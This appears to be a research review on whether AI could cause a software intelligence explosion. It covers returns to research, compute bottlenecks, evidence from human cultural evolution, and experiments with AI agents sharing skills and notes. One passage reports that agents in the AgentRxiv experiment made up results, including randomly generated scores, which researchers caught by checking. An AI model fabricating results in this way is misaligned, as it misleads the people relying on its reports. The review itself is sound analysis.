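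Infinite progress is impossible, so a realistic model needs returns that fall as software approaches some limit. Acceleration could also end well before that limit, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as growth whose rate keeps rising as the technology advances, which excludes temporary bursts.

Progress can still be fast below the threshold. Forethought considers a case with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in less than a year.

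If AI does all the research and hardware is fixed, the steady growth that Yudkowsky thought so unlikely requires λ/δ to be exactly 1. If research effort instead grows by a constant percentage each year for outside reasons, such as hiring, growth settles at a steady rate for any positive δ.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips stays the same, a million additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing time. This is the main objection to a software-only explosion, and its strength depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing power.

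Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, the research effort from computing power K and thinking L is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is less than 1, ρ is negative, and the term with L shrinks toward zero as L grows. F therefore cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times K, however much thinking there is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the research group Epoch AI, which took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only five or six times as fast. Progress would then slow again because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

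Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this changes the threshold in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is greater than 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds δ. If σ is 1, λ first has to be multiplied by the share of research effort that comes from thinking, which makes the condition harder to meet. If σ is less than 1, an explosion requires δ to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, partly because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

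Forethought replies that a figure from factories is a poor guide to AI research. Most such studies cover about a year, in which the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, people reorganize production around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do this in weeks.

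More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that more efficient algorithms do not increase their number. But over the past decade the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, and progress in algorithms still did not slow down. This is probably the strongest point in the reply. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies the underlying question as whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones.

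Forethought's reply still concedes a lot. It puts σ most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress to become at least 30 times faster before limits on computing power stopped the acceleration. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's balance of computing power and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies shifted strongly toward computing power, which implies that it substitutes well for people, with σ about 2.6. When they instead assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically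 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were right. But the second version relies on a guess that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so the data contain almost no variation in the number of large experiments.

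Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists research tasks that only people can do, the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, and the computing power needed to train their successors.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Epoch AI has estimated the returns in several areas by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. According to Forethought, the central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The computer vision estimate is based on the best data, but its plausible range is still 0.8 to 2.4.

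Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it for an AI that does all the research. It doubles the figure because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. It lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new hardware scales on which to find easy improvements. A last reduction, for ideas people will already have used up by 2030, gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

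A median of 1.2 is just above the threshold, and most of the adjustments are judgment calls large enough to move it below. Leaving out the doubling for capability would put the final figure below 1. There is little evidence on how many additional researchers a smarter one is worth, and Ho and Whitfill give an extreme example of why this matters in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would probably change very little.

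Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They put continuous annual growth rates at about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, and assumed that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives returns of about 0.96. If the computing power for experiments stops growing, only the remaining third of research effort benefits from the feedback, and the returns fall to about 0.3. The same correction lowers their estimates based on numbers of published papers from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

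These estimates describe companies that could borrow ideas from outside, and there is no direct estimate for a company that cut itself off. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. They came from work on computer vision and are now standard in language models. Counts of OpenAI's staff and chips leave out the effort behind such ideas, and there is no good record of how much academic research contributed. Ho and Whitfill think that including universities would probably raise the estimated returns, because universities' staff and computing power have grown more slowly than those of companies.

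Forethought simulated what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, using a wide range of values for the returns to research effort, with a median of 1.2. It found about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Much of the speed comes from the initial jump in research effort, which Forethought expects to make software progress about eight times as fast before any feedback begins. Progress could therefore speed up greatly for a time even if the returns are below 1.

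### Four laboratories that share nothing

In the growth equation, the software A and research R can be those of one laboratory or of the whole field. Comparing the two cases gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy slows progress.

Suppose four laboratories have equally good software and each has a quarter of the field's staff and chips. If they pool their work, the research effort is four times what each has alone. With λ = 0.6, the value that Forethought uses, the pooled group at first advances 4^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times as fast as a laboratory working alone. The lone laboratory also takes about 2.3 times as long to reach any later level of software, whatever the value of δ.

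The answer depends mostly on λ. If parallel researchers never got in one another's way, λ would be 1 and an isolated laboratory would start at 25% of the pooled pace. If λ were 0.3, it would start at 66%, because researchers who duplicate more of one another's work when pooled lose less by separating. The example also assumes that sharing has no overhead and that the pooled group uses its staff as effectively as four separate teams would. Separate teams might try more varied approaches, in which case the best of the four would do better than 44%.

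Splitting a population into isolated groups can do much more damage in Henrich's model than in the growth equation, because people in his model have to relearn every skill, whereas nothing is ever forgotten in the growth equation. With α/β = 8, a group of 4,000 improves, but four isolated groups of 1,000 all get worse. The growth equation fits an AI laboratory better because its code and trained models last indefinitely, although the laboratory loses some knowledge when researchers leave.

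A real laboratory can use what others publish while keeping its own work secret. If one of the four did this, it could draw on the research effort of all four, while the other three could draw only on their own combined effort. It would then advance about 19% faster than they would. With returns above 1 and AI doing the research, that advantage would grow. A laboratory that also refused to learn from the others would need more than half of the total research effort to outpace the rest working together. Hanson's warning about isolation therefore applies fully to a laboratory that cuts itself off in both directions, and much less to one that only stops publishing.

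### Three types of intelligence explosion

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers how AI could automate chip research and chip production as well as AI software development. A software explosion needs only AI that improves software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI that improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs both of these plus AI and robots that build chip factories.

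| Type of explosion | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, possibly one company |
| AI-technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 75% | Also the chip industry in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
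| Full-stack | Years to build a new chip factory | About 90% | Also mining, construction and energy firms in many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The odds rise because the physical loops face weaker diminishing returns. Past data suggest that doubling all the inputs to chip research led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Robots that can build everything needed for more robots would double their output whenever their number doubled, and any improvement in their design would raise returns above 1. Davidson and colleagues call these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

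Each additional loop spreads power by involving organizations that an AI company does not control. A software explosion might stay within one company, but only if it were large enough to put that company far ahead. If the company's methods leaked, owning chips would matter more than having started first.

The order of events could matter as much as the type. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, because it involves no physical work and AI companies already have the data needed to automate it. A company that pulled far ahead at that stage could enter later stages with much better AI than the chipmakers and governments it had to bargain with. In their gradual scenario, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Progress then starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots expand the industry, which means many companies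 and countries would take part from the beginning.

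## Evidence from human evolution and experiments on people

Henrich's model is based on the idea that people owe most of their abilities to cumulative culture. Researchers have tested this idea in studies of apes, islanders and students folding paper planes. If the idea is right, human technology fits the distributed account. Whether AI has to develop the same way is a separate and harder question.

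### Apes, toddlers and bumblebees

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

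On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both scored 68%, and the orangutans scored 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration, where the children succeeded 86% of the time, the chimpanzees 10% and the orangutans 7%. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children start out with special skills for absorbing a culture, and that the culture then gives them most of the other abilities that set human adults apart from apes.

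The averages hide differences between tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children did better on the three other tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The groups also differed in maturity, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children's brains had years of growth ahead. The experiment shows that social skills develop early in people, but not how well an adult would reason without a culture to learn from.

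Learning from others also achieves little unless someone has ideas worth copying. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a string-pulling technique spread from one bumblebee that knew it to most of its colony's foragers. Hardly any bees could work out the technique for themselves.

Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that other species also accumulate changes and copy accurately, so these abilities probably don't explain human success. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of Morgan's examples. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex.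 Such changes eventually stop in other species, but human culture keeps developing. Morgan thinks this may be because people can plan long sequences of steps, with goals inside other goals.

*How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, an article in The Conversation, illustrates the difference with the stones that chimpanzees use to crack nuts. Chimpanzees might gradually learn to pick better stones, but they would still be limited by how hard they can swing one by hand. People tied the stone to a stick to make a hammer, and the handle then turned out to be useful for throwing and cutting too.

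The animal examples are disputed. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, says that they typically lack the sustained growth in complexity seen in human culture, and that researchers have never agreed on a clear definition of cumulative culture. But if Morgan and Feldman are right, connecting many AI agents and saving their improvements would not be enough for lasting progress. The agents would also need the ability to set new goals and combine ideas from different fields, which depends at least partly on the individual mind.

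### Islands, toolkits and patents

Henrich's model predicts that larger groups of learners can maintain harder skills. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this on the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16.

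Islands with more people had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times the population but only about five and a half times as many types of tool, which fits the diminishing returns in Henrich's model. But the pattern is loose. Yap had 43 types for about 4,800 people, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 for about 8,000. With ten cases, one or two unusual islands can make a large difference. Read (2012) argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the Oceanian data don't support the model at all.

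*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population size, Kline and Boyd's and a study of small-scale societies that produced their own food. In a similar analysis of 40 such societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food usually predicted toolkits better than population size did.

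Kline and Boyd reasonably explain some of the failures by noting that earlier tests used groups living on continents and had no data on how often those groups met their neighbors. A band of 500 people that regularly trades with ten other bands can learn from far more than 500 people. Vaesen and colleagues' doubt about the successes is equally reasonable, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time boatbuilder gets better through practice, however many other boatbuilders there are. Neither of the two supportive studies ruled out this explanation.

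Tasmania, the case Henrich wanted to explain, now looks like one of the weaker examples. His model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its most difficult skills first. But according to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They probably stopped about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the sea cut them off from Australia. Making a bone point took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder.

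Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model's assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person. Most studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where people learn only from a parent, population size makes no difference. This criticism weakens the case that population size alone determines what a society can do. It is a much weaker objection to the broader claim that people depend on what others have learned, because a child who copies her mother's net still uses a design she could not have invented.

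Patents may be better evidence about AI research than bone points are, because inventors can look up old designs without relearning every skill from a master. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reviews studies of the United States in which patents per person doubled in the two decades after a railroad reached a county. Railroads also bring customers and capital, so better access to ideas is only one possible reason for the increase. The evidence from immigration is stronger. After a 1924 law cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe, American-born inventors obtained 62% fewer patents. If immigrants had only competed with these inventors, the law should have helped them.

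### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Players could see everyone's scores and look at one other player's design at a time. Larger groups lost less of the design knowledge they started with, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep making both kinds of tool.

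In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues kept the number of people the same and changed how many teachers each had. Participants in ten successive "generations" learned from either one or five members of the previous generation how to reproduce an image with editing software or tie rock-climbing knots. Those with five teachers were more skilled, and Henrich and Muthukrishna report that by the last generation the worst of them performed better than the best participant with one teacher. Natural talent varied in both groups but mattered less than access to other people's work.

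Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result in an experiment where 543 students built paper planes. Each student first studied planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. When students studied one plane, average flight distance rose by 1.21 meters over eight generations. With two it rose by 0.22 meters and with four it fell by 0.23 meters, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Students who studied four planes had better ones to copy at the start, but they copied them less accurately.

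The results probably differ because participants in the two earlier experiments could go straight to the most successful design, whereas Fay and colleagues made theirs look at every plane. The folds and flight distances of four planes may be too much to remember. Fay and colleagues also had some students work alone, and those students' planes improved by 1.38 meters. But these students built eight planes each, while everyone else built only one. They had far more practice, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether learning from others helps.

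Being able to see everyone's work can also cause a group to settle on one approach too early. In 2016, Derex and Robert Boyd compared groups of equal size in a game where players combined ingredients into virtual remedies. The best remedies required products from separate lines of development. In fully connected groups, players quickly copied whoever was ahead, and most of the variety disappeared. Partly connected groups kept different lines going long enough to combine them, and found complex remedies that no fully connected group found. The game was designed to reward variety. On a problem with only one good route, the fully connected groups might well have been faster.

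Henrich and Muthukrishna see something similar in the history of cars. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908, the industry concentrated on gasoline for most of a century. The example is suggestive, although the lack of better batteries also held electric cars back.

People can pass on an improvement without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment, Derex and colleagues asked chains of people to move weights on the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but people's understanding of why did not improve. A group can therefore become more capable through copying and selection while its members remain about as clever as before.

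### From human evolution to AI takeoff

People and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only people have cities and spacecraft. AI Impacts has set out the argument that evolution therefore got a sudden increase in returns somewhere near human intelligence, and that AI research might too. If AI research followed the timetable of life on Earth, with 3.8 billion years compressed into 70, the last two million years of human evolution would take about two weeks. That scale is arbitrary, but it shows why some people expect little warning.

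Henrich and Muthukrishna describe simulations of cumulative culture in which bigger brains can hold more knowledge, and more knowledge makes bigger brains worth the extra food and more dangerous births. A species could stay below the threshold for this feedback loop for a very long time and then change quickly after crossing it. Similarly, AI systems might first become good enough at learning alone, after which a small improvement in learning from one another could cause a rapid rise in capability.

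The change in humans may not have been small, since the human brain gained about 56 billion neurons over roughly two million years, according to Henrich and Muthukrishna. The timing is also unclear. *The Acheulean handaxe* reports that technology changed much faster after 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, but finds neither of the two leading explanations convincing. One is that the brain gained a new ability about 100,000 years ago, which does not easily explain why signs of modern behavior appeared in Africa, vanished between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and then came back.

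In 2018, Paul Christiano objected to the argument on different grounds. He argued that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers train and test their models directly on programming and research, so they should find the easy improvements as they go, which would make progress faster but smoother.

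A defender of the analogy can reply that evolution did reward social learning once the feedback loop was under way, and the human rise was still explosive. This shows that a feedback loop can be fast when selection favors it, but Christiano's objection concerns how much unused potential had built up beforehand. That objection is weaker where developers have neglected an ability. For example, if they train models mostly on tasks that start from scratch, models could be much worse than they need to be at building on other agents' discoveries.

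Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the jump in human capabilities to the way knowledge passes between generations in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so evolution can build only on changes to its genes. A human brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture saved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. On this account, culture would have made progress jump without any sudden improvement in the brain itself.

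According to Pope, AI training doesn't have this waste. Developers put most of a project's computing power into one large training run, and the model learns from humanity's accumulated writing. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but the runs grow so fast that reusing the old ones would add little. If each run uses four times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier runs together used only a third as much as the newest. AI therefore could not make a billionfold gain by discovering culture.

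Pope's figures are rough because an update in a brain and a generation of natural selection are different kinds of step. AI models also pass on only part of what they learn to the next generation, since what a model works out for one user is often lost unless someone saves it. If copies of a model could combine everything they learned on the job, as Dwarkesh Patel imagined, they might improve abruptly. But developers can already save agents' notes and train new models on the agents' successes, so the jump would probably be far smaller than the one Pope describes in humans.

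Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, because AI could contribute more than people to AI research, or could seek out its own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition. The argument for either doesn't rely on the analogy with evolution, and we can study early versions of both in existing systems.

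Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, questions whether AI needs culture in the way people did. People had to learn from one another because their brains could grow only so large and their lives were short. The cost of running an AI model grows roughly in proportion to its size, and the model has no natural lifespan. Developers might therefore do better by improving how one system learns alone. Shah still expects AI to learn socially in practice, because that lets it use what people already know.

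Shah's point is another reason to doubt that the social explosions of the past are a guide to AI. Human history is also weak evidence for the single-system account, because the human jump may have come from starting to accumulate culture at all, which happens only once. An AI slightly better at accumulating knowledge would join a human economy that already accumulates it, and would at first be one contributor among many. How long that lasted would depend on how much AI gained from not having to sleep, retire or spend twenty years growing up.

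### How machines copy

Human skills are slow to copy. Singh and colleagues mention adze-makers in the New Guinean village of Langda, who begin their apprenticeship at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level. A company can copy a trained model in minutes or hours, so the number of AI agents is a poor equivalent of population size.

Fast copying helps the owner of a model more than anyone else. An islander who wanted to build a neighbor's canoe could watch the builder, much as a local apprentice would. A closed laboratory's rivals can't watch it work, so outsiders are at a much greater disadvantage in copying closed AI models than they were in copying most traditional tools. This favors the single-system account more than the human record would suggest. Open-weight models reduce this disadvantage because everyone can copy them equally well.

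AI agents also have less varied backgrounds than people, since even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Chance and different instructions can still lead them to different answers. In the American patent studies, counties with more varied surnames, a rough sign of different backgrounds, produced more inventions per person. A thousand copies of a model may be more like one researcher with a thousand times as many hours than like a thousand different researchers.

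Secrecy between laboratories might preserve some of the missing variety. Laboratories that hide their methods but occasionally hire one another's staff are a little like Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, and might explore approaches that a fully open field would abandon too soon. But they are not very separate, since nearly all of them started from the transformer and most can see which rival products are doing well.

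## Experiments in which AI agents learn from one another

Researchers can control AI agents far more tightly than they can control islanders or students. They can start identical copies of a model, let some of them see one another's work, and count every token that each group uses. They can then test whether agents that share work find more than the same agents would have found separately. Several studies report that they do, but few of these studies gave agents working alone an equal budget. When researchers have made the budgets equal, the benefit has usually been small or absent.

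### One budget for revising, copying and acting

Jha and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. Each of their agents has a library of skills, works on its own tasks, and earns reward only for those tasks. A skill can be as simple as a choice among options or as complex as a skill file, a set of written instructions that a model reads when it works on a task.

In each round, an agent first chooses whether to revise one of its own skills, copy the skill another agent has just used, or do neither. It then picks a skill from its library and applies it. Thinking, learning and acting share one token budget, so an agent that deliberates too long about whom to copy may have no tokens left for the task.

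Jha and colleagues compare a population that can copy with an equally large population that cannot, once both have spent the same total:

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

J is the average reward expected from the skills a population is using after its members have spent C tokens in total. Suppose one agent spends 1,000 tokens finding a good skill and four others copy it for 50 tokens each. The group has spent 1,200 tokens, so a fair comparison is with five solo learners who have also spent 1,200 in total. Both groups have five agents searching in parallel, so the copiers cannot score higher merely by dividing the work.

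Reward per token, a simpler measure, can be misleading because a group that stops searching as soon as progress slows will earn more per token than one that keeps going, even if the group that stopped never gets any better. Jha and colleagues therefore distinguish efficient learning, which saves tokens, from effective learning, in which a group outperforms solo learners at the same cost.

### Why good copying narrowed the search

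Their first experiment used a "bandit", a standard test named after slot machines. Ten agents spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options, each with a different average payoff and some random noise. An agent could learn about an option by trying it or by seeing what another agent had just tried and earned.

To check that copying could help at all, Jha and colleagues first tested a hand-designed rule that used no language model. The rule favors options that have given high rewards but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and it chooses whom to observe in the same way. It earned about 26 more points of reward over the 100 rounds with copying than without, mainly because it found good options sooner.

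Three language models did not get this benefit. Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B earned 30%, 42% and 52% less reward per token when they could observe others than when they worked alone. Only the loss for GPT-OSS was statistically significant. For the other two, reward barely changed, and most of the apparent loss came from using more tokens. When token use was matched, none of the three differences was significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models did not benefit from copying, but weaker evidence that copying generally hurts.

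In 93% of comparable cases, the option a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than any it had found for itself. But the agents settled on the same few good options and stopped trying the rest. Each act of copying made sense for the agent that did it but left the group with less to learn from later, which is the mechanism behind Rogers's paradox. Deliberation also used up the budget. Qwen agents that could observe others completed 81% of their turns, compared with 98% for those working alone.

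Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, applying each fix to solo learners too for a fair comparison. Reserving half of the tokens for acting raised the share of turns that Qwen's observers completed by about 20 percentage points. Blocking observation in a random 15% of turns and forcing the agent to try something new led GPT-OSS's observers to sample more options. But neither fix made observers reliably better than solo learners. With tokens reserved, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better when they could copy, while GPT-OSS still did worse. Forced exploration helped Ministral's observers, but it helped the solo learners more.

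The remaining problem is probably one of judgment. An agent has to weigh what it has seen others earn against its own experience, and decide when another experiment is worthwhile. The hand-designed rule does this with a formula, whereas the language models had to reason it out each time.

### Agents that revise one another's instructions

A bandit has a fixed list of options, so agents cannot improve on what they copy. In a second experiment, the agents could write and revise skill files, but not their own code, for a test of following detailed instructions. Jha and colleagues ran populations of five agents for 49 rounds, using GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and scored the resulting skills on 200 examples that the agents had not seen.

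GLM populations that copied were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than solo learners over the course of learning, but the solo learners had nearly caught up by the end. Copying did not make GPT-OSS more accurate, but it reduced token use by a third. At matched cost, the estimated accuracy gain from copying was 0.98 points for GLM and 0.14 for GPT-OSS, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

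Some of GPT-OSS's saving came from the design of the experiment, because an agent had to test a revised skill on 100 examples, while a copied skill came with its existing score. This part of the saving does not mean that the agents learned more effectively, although a company that adopts a published method also avoids some of the testing.

The agents built on one another's work. By the last round, 83% of the skills in use among GPT-OSS agents, and 57% among GLM agents, had at least once been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But these skills came from few starting points. In a typical GPT-OSS population, all five skills traced back to a single early revision, while five solo learners had almost five separate lines of development. GLM populations kept about 2.3 lines, compared with five for solo learners.

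Jha and colleagues found that the timing of observations affected performance. When they allowed each agent exactly four observations, GLM agents that spread them over the whole run finished 2.4 points above those that used them all in the first ten rounds and 3.0 points above solo learners. Waiting gave other agents time to produce something worth copying, much as partial connectivity preserves useful variety in human groups.

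The most encouraging result came when a program, rather than the language model, decided when to copy. In one version, the program chose at random between revising a skill and copying one from another agent. This used over three-quarters fewer tokens than a standard solo search and ended within about a point of its accuracy. At matched cost, GLM scored 1.6 points higher with this method than with the solo search. The difference passed an ordinary significance test, but it was one of many comparisons. A more elaborate rule for choosing whom to copy had no clear advantage over the random one. Sharing may therefore be worthwhile, and the weak point may be the models' own decisions about when to share.

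### Experiments that found accumulation

Other experiments have found more support for cumulative learning. An early one, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) by Jonathan Cook and colleagues, trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning and let each generation observe the one before. When the training balanced imitation with independent exploration, the generations did better than agents that learned for a single lifetime with the same total experience. Most later studies have used a weaker baseline than this single-lifetime comparison. However, the tasks were simple, and equal experience does not guarantee equal computation.

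Schmidgall and Moor (2025) came closer to real research in *AgentRxiv*. They built an archive where automated laboratories, each a team of AI agents, could post papers and read one another's. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small model, to solve a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.2% of them. After 40 papers, a laboratory that could read its own earlier work had raised this to 78.2%, while laboratories without that access levelled off below 74%. Access to earlier work clearly helped, but each laboratory in this comparison worked alone.

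Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 79.8%. They wrote 120 papers for $280, while the single laboratory wrote 40 for $92. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory. If that means seven papers each, as seems likely, the three had written 21 in total, only two fewer than the single laboratory, so sharing saved time but very little work.

Schmidgall and Moor also ran three more laboratories separately, which allows a fairer comparison. These averaged 77.4%, and the three that shared averaged 78.7%. If the separate laboratories cost about as much as the first one, sharing gained 1.3 points at roughly equal cost. A gain this small could easily be luck, because a score near 78% on 500 problems has a sampling error of almost two points, and the laboratories picked their best methods using the same problems that determined the score.

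Some of the papers reported results that the agents had made up, including scores that their code had generated at random. Schmidgall and Moor checked the reported accuracies by hand. Without such checks, errors can spread through a shared archive as easily as discoveries do.

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a population of small language models that solved mathematics problems and relied on checking one another's work. A solution entered their shared memory only if every other model judged it correct. All the models then trained on the best solutions. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points and finished 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best of six methods in which a model learns without such a group.

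The improvement depended on the unanimous check, which brought the models' average to 54.8%. Without it, the ratchet retained mistakes and the average fell to 37.8%, below the 41.5% they had scored before any of this training.

Zhuang does not compare the methods using the same amount of computing power, which matters because having every model check every solution takes a lot of it. The two smallest models gained the most, so part of the improvement may have been distillation from the stronger ones. Distillation cannot explain all of the improvement, since the strongest model also improved, by 8.8 points.

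Agents can also pass on partial knowledge as advice. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, designed agents that work out the rules of simple video games and write them down as short programs. A language model turns those rules into advice for the next player and helps that player interpret the advice. In each chain, ten agents played one after another, with two lives each. In the eight games that the first player had not mastered, later players scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards progress and speed.

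Each chain was compared with its first player, who had only two lives, while the whole chain had 20. A lone agent typically solved all ten games within ten lives. The experiment therefore shows that agents can pass on knowledge in words, but it gives no reason to prefer ten agents with two lives each to one agent with more lives. Later players in a chain also sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One game had two good strategies, and advice about one could keep later players from discovering the other.

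### Agents with their own notes and languages

Cumulative culture needs some way to store and transmit what a group has learned. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can create one themselves by inventing a language. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms, the other knew the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the agents could discuss conventions between rounds, those based on leading models invented codes that most people could not read.

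After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that could see up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Each additional round of history raised the new pair's success rate by about 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also compared the new pair with the original pair continuing together. The new pair did better with one GPT 5.4 code (97% against 85%) but much worse with one Opus 4.7 code (55% against 94%).

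Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, could not develop a code of its own but could partly learn one that a stronger model had invented. A population might therefore need only a few innovators. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested only one hand-over, and did not test whether a code improves as it passes through a series of newcomers. They gave both pairs the same limit on message length but did not compare how much computing each pair used in total.

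*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a much longer simulation, in which agents search for food, reproduce, die, and write notes that others can read and edit. In the main version, the longest chain of notes building on earlier notes averaged 175 steps. The chains stayed short when agents could write notes but not read existing ones. This baseline is not very informative, because agents need to read notes to build on them deliberately.

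An AI judge decided which notes had influenced which, and no external task measured whether later notes were more useful. Populations that could not read the notes survived longer, for an average of 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 for those that could. Each run ended when its population died out, so the runs did not use equal resources. The results are evidence that agents will elaborate on shared texts, but the longer and more complicated plans they produce are not necessarily better.

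### Teams against single agents

Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from making more attempts. If five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts, assuming the answer makes up half of the tokens in an ordinary attempt. A single model could use that many tokens to answer 20 times and choose its most common answer.

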